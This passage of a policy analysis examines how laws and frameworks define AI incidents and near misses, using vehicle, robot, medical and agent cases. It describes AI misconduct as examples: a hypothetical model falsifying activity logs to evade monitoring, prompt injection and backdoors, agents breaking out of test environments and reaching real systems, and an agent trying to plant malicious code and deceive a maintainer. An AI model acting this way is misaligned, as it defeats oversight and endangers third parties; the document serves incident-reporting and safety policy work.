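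2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth category does not require an injury. Suppose a model that manages a developer's computers falsifies its activity log to keep the monitoring software from stopping it, and an engineer finds out before anything else happens. The developer may have to report this even though nobody was in danger.

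But the category covers only models that deceive their own developer, outside tests meant to provoke deception. It excludes a model that deceives a customer, or one that nearly kills someone through a simple error. The likelihood test is also unusual, because "materially increased" compares the risk with what it was before. An event could therefore meet the test even if the absolute probability of catastrophe remained small, provided that the event had raised it enough.

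SB 53 also sets a shorter, 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This deadline applies only to events that already fall into one of the four categories, so it does not create a separate duty to report near misses. If thieves copy a model's weights and police recover them before anyone uses them, the first category does not apply, because it requires death or injury. That category does cover harm with outside causes, such as theft.

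The final amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident". An earlier version tied safety incidents to much larger harms, namely the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. A developer that operates in both states can now use one test to decide what to report, but both laws leave the same gap for ordinary near misses.

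### Loss of control as the harm

On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" or "SI" because an executive order directs US agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

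The document defines a *control incident* as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. According to the National Law Review, a *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

Under these definitions, the harm is the loss of control, and no injury is required. For example, an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation causes a control incident. If an agent switches off a robot arm's speed limit in an empty building at night, that is a control incident and perhaps also a near miss in which a worker could have been killed. If a permission setting stops the agent from switching off the limit, the event is probably a control near-miss. That event is two steps away from an injury, so a company should not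 count it as a near miss for injury.

A risk meets the likelihood test if it is either "imminent" or "reasonably foreseeable". An imminent risk was about to materialise, much as in the everyday sense of "almost", but a reasonably foreseeable one need not have come close. The second condition will therefore decide most cases, and almost any attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions could count.

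The agencies are much stricter about outside causes. They count an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, so those actions are not control incidents. The same applies to actions caused by a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built into the model.

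The exclusion exists because US law already defines cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, while the new category is for events in which the AI system itself is the source. Developers also learn something different from an agent that departs from its task unprompted than from one that an attacker has hijacked. The co-founder of a security company, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls the exclusion a blind spot for organisations that such agents might harm. He sells security services, so he has an interest in a wider definition, but the criticism is fair from the victim's side, because a worker in the path of a robot arm is in the same danger whether or not an attacker caused the movement. Case E showed why it is better to record the cause in its own field than to drop the event.

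The exclusion could also be hard to apply. An agent may read a malicious instruction, follow part of it and then do something the attacker never asked for. To know which definition applied, investigators would first have to decide which of the agent's actions the attacker directed.

### Should reporting be mandatory?

None of the laws above contains a general duty to report AI near misses. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.

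Kara argues that the law should require AI developers to disclose events that serve as warnings, since the next one could go unreported. In several recent cases, AI agents broke out of test environments. People learned of these cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents had broken into, and voluntary statements by AI firms, rather than through existing reporting laws. California officials said that even the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell below the state's reporting threshold. The EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident or require developers to share what they learn.

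The Hugging Face breach supports a slightly different conclusion from the one he draws. Agents did get into Hugging Face's systems, so for the company it was not a near miss. California's law left it out because nobody died or was injured. Lawmakers could close that gap by extending the law to cover serious damage to third parties, without mentioning near misses.

The better argument for requiring companies to report near misses is that harm is rare and companies may not volunteer what they know. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also describe how the US railway regulator copied aviation's voluntary, confidential reporting scheme, down to having NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share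 technical details, so they may behave more like the railways than the airlines.

Reporting mandates can also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumers made about 10% fewer complaints of identity theft where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Breaches are actual harms, so it is uncertain whether a duty to report near misses would have the same effect.

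The arguments against mandatory reporting come mostly from people who favour incident reporting in some form. Their concerns are vague thresholds, the volume of reports and legal exposure.

Deciding whether an event could have killed someone takes more judgement than establishing that it did, and a company that must report on itself has a reason to judge leniently. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near miss among the field's unsolved problems. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers responded to unclear US rules on which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety, and one company later recalled its cars for the same faults. Companies could easily evade the definitions in this section in the same way, by disputing whether a harm was "plausible" or "reasonably foreseeable".

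Wei and Heim warn that a threshold must not be so low that reports of doubtful value overwhelm the reporting system. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the same concern explains why the Commission's draft guidance sets a high bar for reporting infringements of rights. If a hypothetical manufacturer had 10,000 warehouse vehicles, and the scanner on each had to correct the vision model once a week, a duty to report every near miss would produce 520,000 reports a year. At half an hour per report, a regulator would need about 150 full-time staff to read them. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure counts once or every time it happens, which in this example could change the total from 520,000 reports to one.

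According to Latham & Watkins, a report under Article 73 can lead to measures such as a recall or a sales ban within seven days, and companies may also face civil claims. The National Law Review article predicts that the US definitions of control incidents and near-misses will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, even though the document that contains them is voluntary. Neither firm opposes reporting, but their advice is likely to make companies cautious about describing an event as one that could have killed someone.

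Wei and Heim conclude that reporting systems meant to help people learn tend to need the opposite design from those meant to hold companies to account. They note a consensus that people who report near misses should not face punishment, and they call fear of reprisal a primary reason individuals stay silent. That may be too strong, since van der Schaaf and Kanse's diary study, which they cite, did not find fear to be a reason. A promise of immunity would not persuade people who see no point in reporting, but a legal duty might.

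Kara partly accepts the objection about exposure, since he proposes trials of *safe harbours*, which would protect developers who report early and candidly. The other two objections are strong against a duty to report every near miss, but much weaker against a duty limited to a few defined kinds. US device manufacturers already have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody but could kill if they happened again. A similar rule for AI could require reports of events in which a written safeguard against death or serious injury failed, and only yearly totals of events in which it worked. The manufacturer of the 10,000 vehicles would then report a yearly total of routine scanner stops, and report individually the few occasions when the scanner failed too.

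Everything else could go through a voluntary channel. Slides from a US government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal notices to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Minor near misses belong in that exchange. The evidence on accident triangles also supports giving priority to near misses that could have killed someone.

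### Case B under each text

In Case B, the vision model fails to detect a worker, the vehicle keeps going, and she jumps out of the way. The table shows how each text would treat the event.

| Text | Must harm have occurred? | How likely must harm have been? | Outside causes | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes for an incident, no for a hazard | Plausible | Included, even misuse | Serious AI hazard |
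| AI Incident Database | No | "Near", with no figure | Included if an AI system is implicated | Counts if someone submits it |
| CSET's reporting components | No | Builds on the OECD's definition | Builds on the OECD's definition | Near miss, reported as an incident |
| Wei and Heim | No | Possible | Attacks that compromise the system are separate | Near miss, but they write about general-purpose AI |
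| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Yes | No test, because harm must occur | Indirect causes are enough | Not reportable |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Yes | No test, because harm must occur | Indirect causes are enough | Does not apply |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Yes, except for deception of the developer | For deception, a materially increased catastrophic risk | Theft of a model counts if it leads to injury | Does not apply |
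| US agencies' control near-miss | No | Reasonably foreseeable or imminent | Excluded if an adversary directed the action | Does not apply |

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 55 cover the most capable general-purpose models, so they do not apply to a vision model that recognises people in a warehouse, which is a much simpler product. The US agencies' definitions concern agents that depart from their instructions, but the vehicle in Case B followed its instructions when it drove down the aisle and failed to detect who was there.

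Article 73 could apply to the vehicle if the law classifies its vision model as high-risk. The model does not clearly fit any of the eight uses in Annex III, so it would have to qualify under the rules on products. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* gives two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and it must need an assessment by an outside body. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's May 2026 draft counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, and includes machinery among the covered products. The vision model therefore seems to meet the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on what kind of assessment the vehicle needs.

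Case B would not be reportable even if the system were classified as high-risk, because the worker was unhurt. If she had broken her hip jumping clear, the model's mistake would have led indirectly to serious harm. Under the rules for products that apply from August 2028, the provider would have up to 15 days to report it.

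## Vehicles, robots and medical devices

AI laws and frameworks describe near misses with words such as "plausible" and "reasonably foreseeable" but give no figures. Traffic engineers can be more precise because a driverless car records the position and speed of everything its sensors detect. They can use these records to calculate how many seconds or metres separated the car from a collision.

### Measuring closeness on the road

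Engineers call the resulting figures *surrogate safety measures*, because they use them in place of crash counts when crashes are too rare to compare. Three are common:

- **Time to collision** is how long two road users would take to meet if both kept their present speed and course. When a car approaches something straight ahead, this is the gap divided by the closing speed, d / v.
- **Required deceleration** is the steady braking that would just avoid contact. A car that brakes at a rate a from speed v needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop, so stopping within a gap d requires a = v² / 2d.
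- **Post-encroachment time** applies where two paths cross. It is the interval between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other arriving there.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a van stopped 12 m ahead. The time to collision is 12 / 10 = 1.2 seconds, and the required deceleration is 10² / (2 × 12), or about 4.2 m/s². A car can brake at roughly 8 m/s² on a dry road, so it can still stop. If it waits half a second before braking, the gap shrinks to 7 m and the required deceleration rises to about 7.1 m/s², which is close to the limit.

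Time to collision can mislead on its own, because the same value can describe very different events.

| Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.4 m/s² |
| 12 m | 10 m/s | 1.2 s | 4.2 m/s² |
| 24 m | 20 m/s | 1.2 s | 8.3 m/s² |

The first row could describe a car creeping into a parking space, while the third probably describes a crash. Neither measure accounts for what would be hit, so a van and a child at the same distance produce the same figures. The analyst has to record potential severity separately, as with the airprox categories.

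Post-encroachment time captures events that the other two measures miss. If a cyclist clears a crossing point 0.8 seconds before a car reaches it, the two may never have been on a collision course, in which case there was no time to collision to measure. But the car would have hit a slightly slower cyclist. The 0.8 seconds measures the "shift in time" in the definition attributed to OSHA.

A vehicle cannot measure its distance from someone it has not detected. In Case B, the vehicle's vision model did not detect the worker, so a log based on that model would show an empty aisle and no close encounter. Such logs can therefore omit the most dangerous failures unless a second sensor, such as a fixed warehouse camera, tracks people independently.

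### From close calls to crashes

An engineer can predict crashes by counting the encounters that fall below shorter and shorter times to collision, then extending the trend to zero, where contact occurs. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters in a year with a time to collision below 2 seconds, 200 below 1.5, 40 below 1 and 8 below 0.5. Each half-second step divides the count by five, so the engineer would expect about 1.6 crashes. Statisticians extrapolate more carefully with *extreme value theory*, a set of methods for estimating how often events more extreme than those in the data occur.

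This works only if crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses in the log. That is a reasonable assumption for late braking, because a car that brakes slightly later hits what it would otherwise have just missed. But crashes in which the car fails to detect a pedestrian and never brakes have a different cause, and their number could double without changing any of the four counts above. The common cause hypothesis therefore matters as much for precise measurements as for handwritten reports.

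A short time to collision is good evidence that an encounter was dangerous, but weaker evidence of how many crashes a fleet will have. Engineers should check crash forecasts against later crashes that were not used to make them. Software updates make this harder for driverless cars, because an update can change how the cars behave before enough crashes have occurred to test the forecast for the previous version.

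### Simulating a slower driver

Many near misses in traffic end safely because another person reacts in time. Suppose a driverless car pulls out and stops across the path of a motorist who is 12 m away and travelling at 10 m/s. She brakes almost at once and stops short. Like the worker's jump in Case B, her quick reaction is weak evidence of what would happen with a different motorist.

A developer can examine this by *counterfactual simulation*. The developer replays the recorded scene on a computer, keeps the driverless car's movements as they were, and gives the other driver a different reaction. With braking of 8 m/s², the motorist needs 6.25 m to stop, which leads to these results:

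| Delay before she brakes | Gap when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 10 m | Stops 3.75 m short |
| 0.5 s | 7 m | Stops 0.75 m short |
| 0.8 s | 4 m | Hits the car at 6 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 2 m | Hits the car at about 8.2 m/s |

Any delay longer than about 0.58 seconds leads to a collision. If 70% of drivers would take longer than that, the conditional probability of a collision is 0.7, even though the actual driver stopped with room to spare.

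The warehouse worker's reflexes didn't count as a safeguard because nobody had tested them. Drivers' reactions are easier to count because researchers can measure reaction times across many people, and the analyst can assume the motorist is as reliable as an ordinary driver. But the result depends on which drivers the developer treats as ordinary. A simulation in which every motorist is alert will make the driverless car's mistake look less serious than one in which some are looking at a phone. A developer that relies on such a simulation should publish the reaction times it assumed.

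### What the vehicle rules collect

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports under a standing order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which assist a human driver.

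Companies subject to the order have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the vehicle strikes a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes after which a vehicle needs towing. Companies report many less serious automated driving crashes monthly, including those with more than $1,000 of expected property damage.

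A vehicle can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything if its steering or braking contributed to another vehicle's impact. The driverless car's operator would have had to report a crash if the motorist in the simulation had swerved into a lamp post to avoid the car, but does not have to report the near miss because she stopped in time.

When NHTSA consulted on renewing the order in 2026, it received fourteen comments and decided to keep the requirements unchanged. It decided against requiring reports of "near-misses or successful automated interventions" because they would increase the burden on industry. NHTSA estimates the current burden at 19,208 hours a year across all the companies covered, roughly the work of eleven full-time employees.

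That objection is weaker against yearly totals, like those suggested for routine scanner stops. A car that already calculates its time to collision can count how often that time falls below one second, and a company could send NHTSA that count along with the miles driven. The count would miss close calls with people the car did not detect, but it would still add to NHTSA's reporting system, which the agency describes as an early-warning mechanism even though reporting currently begins only after an impact.

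NHTSA issued the current version of the order in April 2025, and it took effect that June. In May 2026 the agency asked the Office of Management and Budget, which approves federal data collection, to authorise it for three more years. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a formal regulation, and companies and the public could then comment again on what it should cover.

A new United Nations regulation on automated driving may go further. A forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where many governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation fails only if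 more than a fifth of them do.

Under the draft UN regulation, manufacturers would have to keep monitoring their vehicles' performance after sale (UN News, 2026). They would also have to report what Connected Automated Driving's summary, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, calls "critical and significant occurrences". An occurrence need not be a crash, so this wording could cover near misses. The number reported would depend on how strictly manufacturers and regulators interpret "significant".

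### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

A rule based on crashes would cover an incident in which a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, hit a child. It would leave out the repeated incidents in which Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and a stop sign extended. Drivers must wait when they see these signals because children may be crossing.

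In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). The car had touched nobody, so the standing order did not require a report. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concluded that other such incidents had probably happened before.

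Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the way. Near misses from earlier months could not have revealed this behaviour, because it appeared only with the new release.

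Waymo reported no collisions and said its pedestrian detection systems worked normally while its cars passed the buses. Those systems are a planned control, so the classification should count them at their usual reliability, but whether a child stepped out as a car passed was a matter of luck.

By the time of a letter in NHTSA's file, the Austin school district in Texas had counted 19 illegal passings by Waymo cars. In one of them, or about 5%, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. If one in ten such encounters led to a serious injury (an invented figure), the chance of one would be about 0.5% for each passing, or roughly 10% across all 19. A single event is a weak basis for the 5%, but it is enough to show that the absence of injuries proves little about safety.

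NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an event on 12 January 2026 in which another person's action played a larger part. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends improvements. A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were out.

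The remote agent was part of the operation, not a third party, because Waymo had arranged for a human to answer such questions. The agent therefore counts as a failed barrier and gets no credit in the grade. The car was also designed to act on one person's answer, and a second check might have caught the mistake.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Those drivers were third parties, but their conduct doesn't make the Waymo car's pass less serious, because the fifth vehicle to pass puts a child in as much danger as the first.

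Waymo has argued that its cars perform better around school buses than people do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer refers to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, compared with about two dozen by Waymo cars when the investigation opened. These totals don't account for the number of encounters with school buses, and human drivers have far more of them. The same officer said that Waymo's cars handle thousands of these encounters each week, but that figure covers the whole country.

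Waymo installed a software fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because a citation depends on somebody noticing and reporting the event. Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring, and it never led to a citation.

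### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic, on the side away from the approaching Waymo car, and hurried across the road in front of the car she had left. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

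This was an accident if the harm considered is minor injury, and a near miss if it is death. It was reportable because the car had struck a pedestrian, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) cites the crash report as the reason for opening an investigation. The regulator learned of this one minor injury within days through the standing order, but it learned of the school bus passings through the news, even though some of them may have come closer to killing a child.

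Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it touched the girl, as Education Week (2026) reports. That claim makes it possible to estimate how much the car's initial speed mattered. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the *square* of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Here the reduction was at least 17² − 6² = 253. At other starting speeds, the same braking over the same distance gives:

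- At the 25 mph limit where the crash occurred, the impact speed would be √(25² − 253), or about 19 mph.
- At 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 225, so the car would have stopped before reaching her.

The calculation assumes that the girl was in the same place and that the car began braking at the same distance from her. But at 25 mph the car would have travelled further before its brakes took effect, so the impact would probably have been harder. A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the crash site.

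Whether the car's low speed was luck depends on why it was going at 17 mph. It had just turned at a stop sign. If it was still accelerating, the girl was lucky to cross there and not further up the street. If Waymo had programmed its cars to go slowly past schools at drop-off time, the low speed was a planned control and deserves credit. NHTSA's investigation into how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones should help to answer this.

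The girl was a third party who began the sequence by crossing between vehicles, and she was also its victim. Her action should not lower the grade, because an operator should expect children to run into the road outside a school at half past eight on a school morning. No bystander stopped the event. The car's own braking kept the injury minor. That braking passes the audit because Waymo can test it, whereas the worker's reflexes in Case B did not pass.

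Waymo defended the car with its own counterfactual simulation, in which an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the claim is important if it is right. But if the simulated driver also approaches at 17 mph, the simulation does not test whether a careful person would already have slowed down on seeing a school, a queue of cars and other children. Slowing by 2 mph might have prevented the collision. Because the simulation models only reaction times, it cannot be used to settle NHTSA's question of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution".

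The collision also bears on the school bus cases, in which Waymo said its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians. In Santa Monica, the same generation of the system detected a child emerging from behind a vehicle, braked hard and still hit her. A stopped bus can hide a child in the same way. The analyst should therefore credit pedestrian detection with making a collision less severe, but should not assume it would have prevented one.

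### A robot arm at close range

Robot arms and people often work close together, so a tenth of a second can determine whether someone gets hurt. For an arm that must stop before a person reaches it, the minimum safe distance is the sum of how far the person walks before the arm has stopped, how far the arm moves before its brakes act, and how far it moves while braking.

Suppose a technician walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that moves towards her at 1 m/s. The sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, covering 0.15 m. The minimum distance is:

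1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 m

If a person walks toward a robot arm and it starts to react only when she is 0.6 m away, closer than the safety margin allows, the margin has failed, even if she happens to stop and the arm never touches her. A company can log every such breach without judging how alarming it looked.

In an invented event with this arm, the technician kneels to pick up a dropped part. A camera system should stop the arm when anyone comes within 0.9 m, but it does not recognise a kneeling person. The gripper swings past her head at a distance of 10 cm and stops when it reaches the end of its programmed movement. Had it been heading straight for her at that distance, the time to collision would have been 0.1 seconds. The controller takes that long to react, so the arm would not have started braking before contact.

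This is a near miss for serious injury. The camera system failed, nothing else would have stopped the arm, and nobody intervened. The 10 cm gap was luck unless an engineer had set and tested a limit on where the gripper could go. In that case, the limit was a control that worked. The company should also check how often people kneel there. If technicians kneel there every day, the event was likely to happen again, even if it looked unusual to the person who reported it.

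If the arm's moving parts weigh 20 kg, they carry only 10 J at 1 m/s, far below either of Hallowell's energy thresholds. As with the slow warehouse vehicle, this figure doesn't account for the risk of crushing, so a robot company that uses his method should count trapping as a separate hazard.

### Medical devices that change after the event

The FDA's malfunction test depends on what would follow if the same malfunction happened again. For a pump, it is fairly clear what counts as the same malfunction. An AI system may have new software by the time anyone reviews the event, and the test can then give different results for the old software and the new.

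*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for hospitals to review errors and near misses involving AI. One of its illustrative cases, which is not an actual report to the FDA, concerns methotrexate. Patients with some forms of arthritis take this drug once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. The patient's medication history is incomplete, and a pill bottle from elsewhere is labelled for daily use. An AI tool that helps prepare repeat prescriptions follows the label and recommends a daily dose.

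If the tool is legally a medical device, the manufacturer should report the malfunction even if a pharmacist notices the mistake and the patient takes nothing.

Suppose the manufacturer releases a corrected version ten days later, within the 30 days it has to report. It might argue that the malfunction cannot recur because the faulty version no longer exists. If regulators accepted this argument, the companies that update their software fastest would report the least, and regulators would learn of a fault only when a correction had failed. The FDA's presumption that a malfunction will recur supports a stricter reading, in which the manufacturer judges the risk of recurrence from the version that failed. Under that reading, the update does not remove the reason to report, though the report can describe it as a remedy.

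The school bus cases show why a correction is weak evidence that a malfunction will not recur. Waymo identified a specific fault, tested a fix and installed it in every affected car, but its cars still passed stopped buses. On 12 January, a car did so after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, which was not the cause Waymo had described. The fix may have worked if the malfunction is defined as "the software tries to get out of the bus's way", but the malfunction recurred if it is defined as "the car passes a stopped school bus". **The recurrence test should use the description closest to the harm**, because the danger to a child is the same whatever the cause.

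In the methotrexate case, that description would be "the tool recommends a dangerous dose". Mui and colleagues suggest a fixed check on how often a patient takes methotrexate, and pharmacist review of high-risk prescriptions. The fixed check would probably prevent this error, but the tool would still tend to rely on wrong labels, which could lead it to recommend a dangerous dose of another drug.

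An AI system may also give different answers to the same question, so failing to reproduce an error does not show that it will not recur. If the tool recommends the daily dose in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that the error will not appear in 100 repeat runs (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 300 runs, the chance falls to about 5%. The manufacturer should therefore state how many times it repeated the test and with which version.

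This is possible only if someone keeps the right records. Mui and colleagues ask reviewers to preserve the input, the output, the version and any logs. However, the form for clinicians includes the tool's name but not its version. Investigators may add the version later, but by then an update may have replaced it. The date doesn't reliably identify the version either, because several can be in use at once. Waymo's fix took twelve days to reach all its cars, so two cars in the same street could have behaved differently around the same bus. The software should attach its version number to every output automatically.

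Another weakness of the proposed form for near misses is that its "potential harm" field covers both harm that occurred and harm that could have, so a reader cannot tell from that field whether the patient took the drug. Two clinicians who classified five cases with the framework agreed on all 20 of their classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's four authors. The trial covered causes and remedies and did not test whether reviewers agreed on how serious each event was. A hospital that adopts the form should record actual and potential harm in separate fields and have people who did not design the form grade the same events.

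## General-purpose models and agents

A tool that recommends drug doses performs a single task, and if it fails, the patient is at risk. A *general-purpose AI model*, such as a large language model, can answer questions on almost any subject. An *AI agent* built on such a model can also write software, send messages and fill in forms. The same fault could waste someone's time or cause a death, depending on who is using the model and for what.

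### From an output to an injury

When the warehouse vehicle's vision model misses a worker, an injury may be seconds away. A language model's output usually leads to injury only after more steps. For example, if a model gives a user instructions for making a poison, people are hurt only if the user intends to poison someone, the instructions are correct, the user gets the materials and prepares them correctly, and nobody intervenes in time.

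If each of these five conditions has a 1 in 10 chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance of harm is 1 in 100,000. But nobody has measured these chances. If each could be anywhere from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5, the chance of harm could range from about 3 in 10 million to 3 in 10,000, a thousandfold difference. In the warehouse, uncertainty about whether a worker could get clear changed the result only ninefold.

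Most of the steps also depend on the choices of people, who, unlike equipment, may respond to a safeguard by trying to get around it. A user whose request the model refuses may reword it or go to another model. Someone determined enough to do that is probably more likely to persist at every later step too, so an analyst who uses average figures for each step will underestimate the danger from such a user.

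General-purpose models also have little accident history. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has decades of records on pumps and generators, while AI developers often replace a model within months. Some of the history is missing because nobody looked for it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for closer review while searching for models that had reached the open internet. It did not find a January incident until August.

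### Five kinds of event

Three of the five kinds of event below can be near misses for physical harm: a harmful answer that nobody used, an attack that police stopped, and an agent's unauthorised action. The other two, a refused request and a bad result in a sealed simulation, cannot be near misses for physical harm.

**A refused request.** If a user asks for help with a poisoning and the model refuses, a planned safeguard has worked at the first step. The developer should count these refusals but not record them as near misses, as with routine scanner stops in the warehouse. The user may still be planning a murder, which is a reason to consider calling the police, but the model's answer has not increased the danger to the victim.

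A harmful answer can be a near miss even if nobody acts on it. Suppose a father asks a model how much paracetamol to give his two-year-old, and it recommends ten times the safe dose. He checks the packet and gives the right amount. This is a life-threatening near miss, because the developer cannot rely on every parent to check.

If a researcher gets the same answer while testing the model, that conversation puts no child at risk. But if the public uses the same model, it may give other parents that answer, so the developer should record a hazardous condition. If the user who received the poison instructions was merely curious, a safeguard failed, but most of the steps leading to an injury had not happened. The event is a near miss only if there is evidence that he meant to use the instructions and could have done so.

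Suppose a man plans an attack with useful advice from a model and buys what he needs, but police arrest him on his way to the target. This is a near miss for the people he meant to attack, but it is a near miss involving AI only if the advice made the attack more likely or more deadly. If the model gave him only train times, the case would not qualify, because a printed timetable would have helped him as much.

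The police are a third party, so the developer deserves credit for the arrest only if its own procedures led to it, for example through a tested process for spotting such users and alerting the police. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. That case counts as an accident, but the same activity would have been part of a near miss if a report had led police to stop the shooter.

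When an agent acts on real systems without permission, the classification depends on what those systems control. An agent that deletes a company's sales records has caused damage, but nobody was in physical danger. If it changes the settings on a hospital's infusion pumps and a nurse changes them back before the next patient arrives, the event is a near miss for loss of life. The analyst should be able to say who might have been hurt and how.

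**A bad result in a simulation.** Suppose an agent running a simulated waterworks poisons a simulated town. This reveals a hazard but is not a near miss, because nobody was exposed, just as a crash test with a dummy is not a near miss for a driver. People are deliberately absent from a simulation, whereas in Case D the warehouse aisle was empty by coincidence and the real vehicle might return when people were there.

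That reasoning applies only if the simulation is isolated from real systems, and that isolation has to be tested like any other barrier. In some of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its model Claude that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner had left access open. Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. An Anthropic employee told a California hearing in August 2026 that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, according to a transcript from CalMatters.

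### The UK institute's July runs

Three cases from 2026 illustrate these distinctions. In each, an agent acted on real systems in a way its operator had not intended.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused the code.

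AISI has found no resulting harm. The event was a near miss for anyone who would have installed the altered software, but AISI's account shows no credible path to a physical injury. The software could cause one only if a machine that could hurt someone depended on it.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The student said he began to doubt his conclusion when the agent argued back, then tested the code safely and confirmed that it was malicious.

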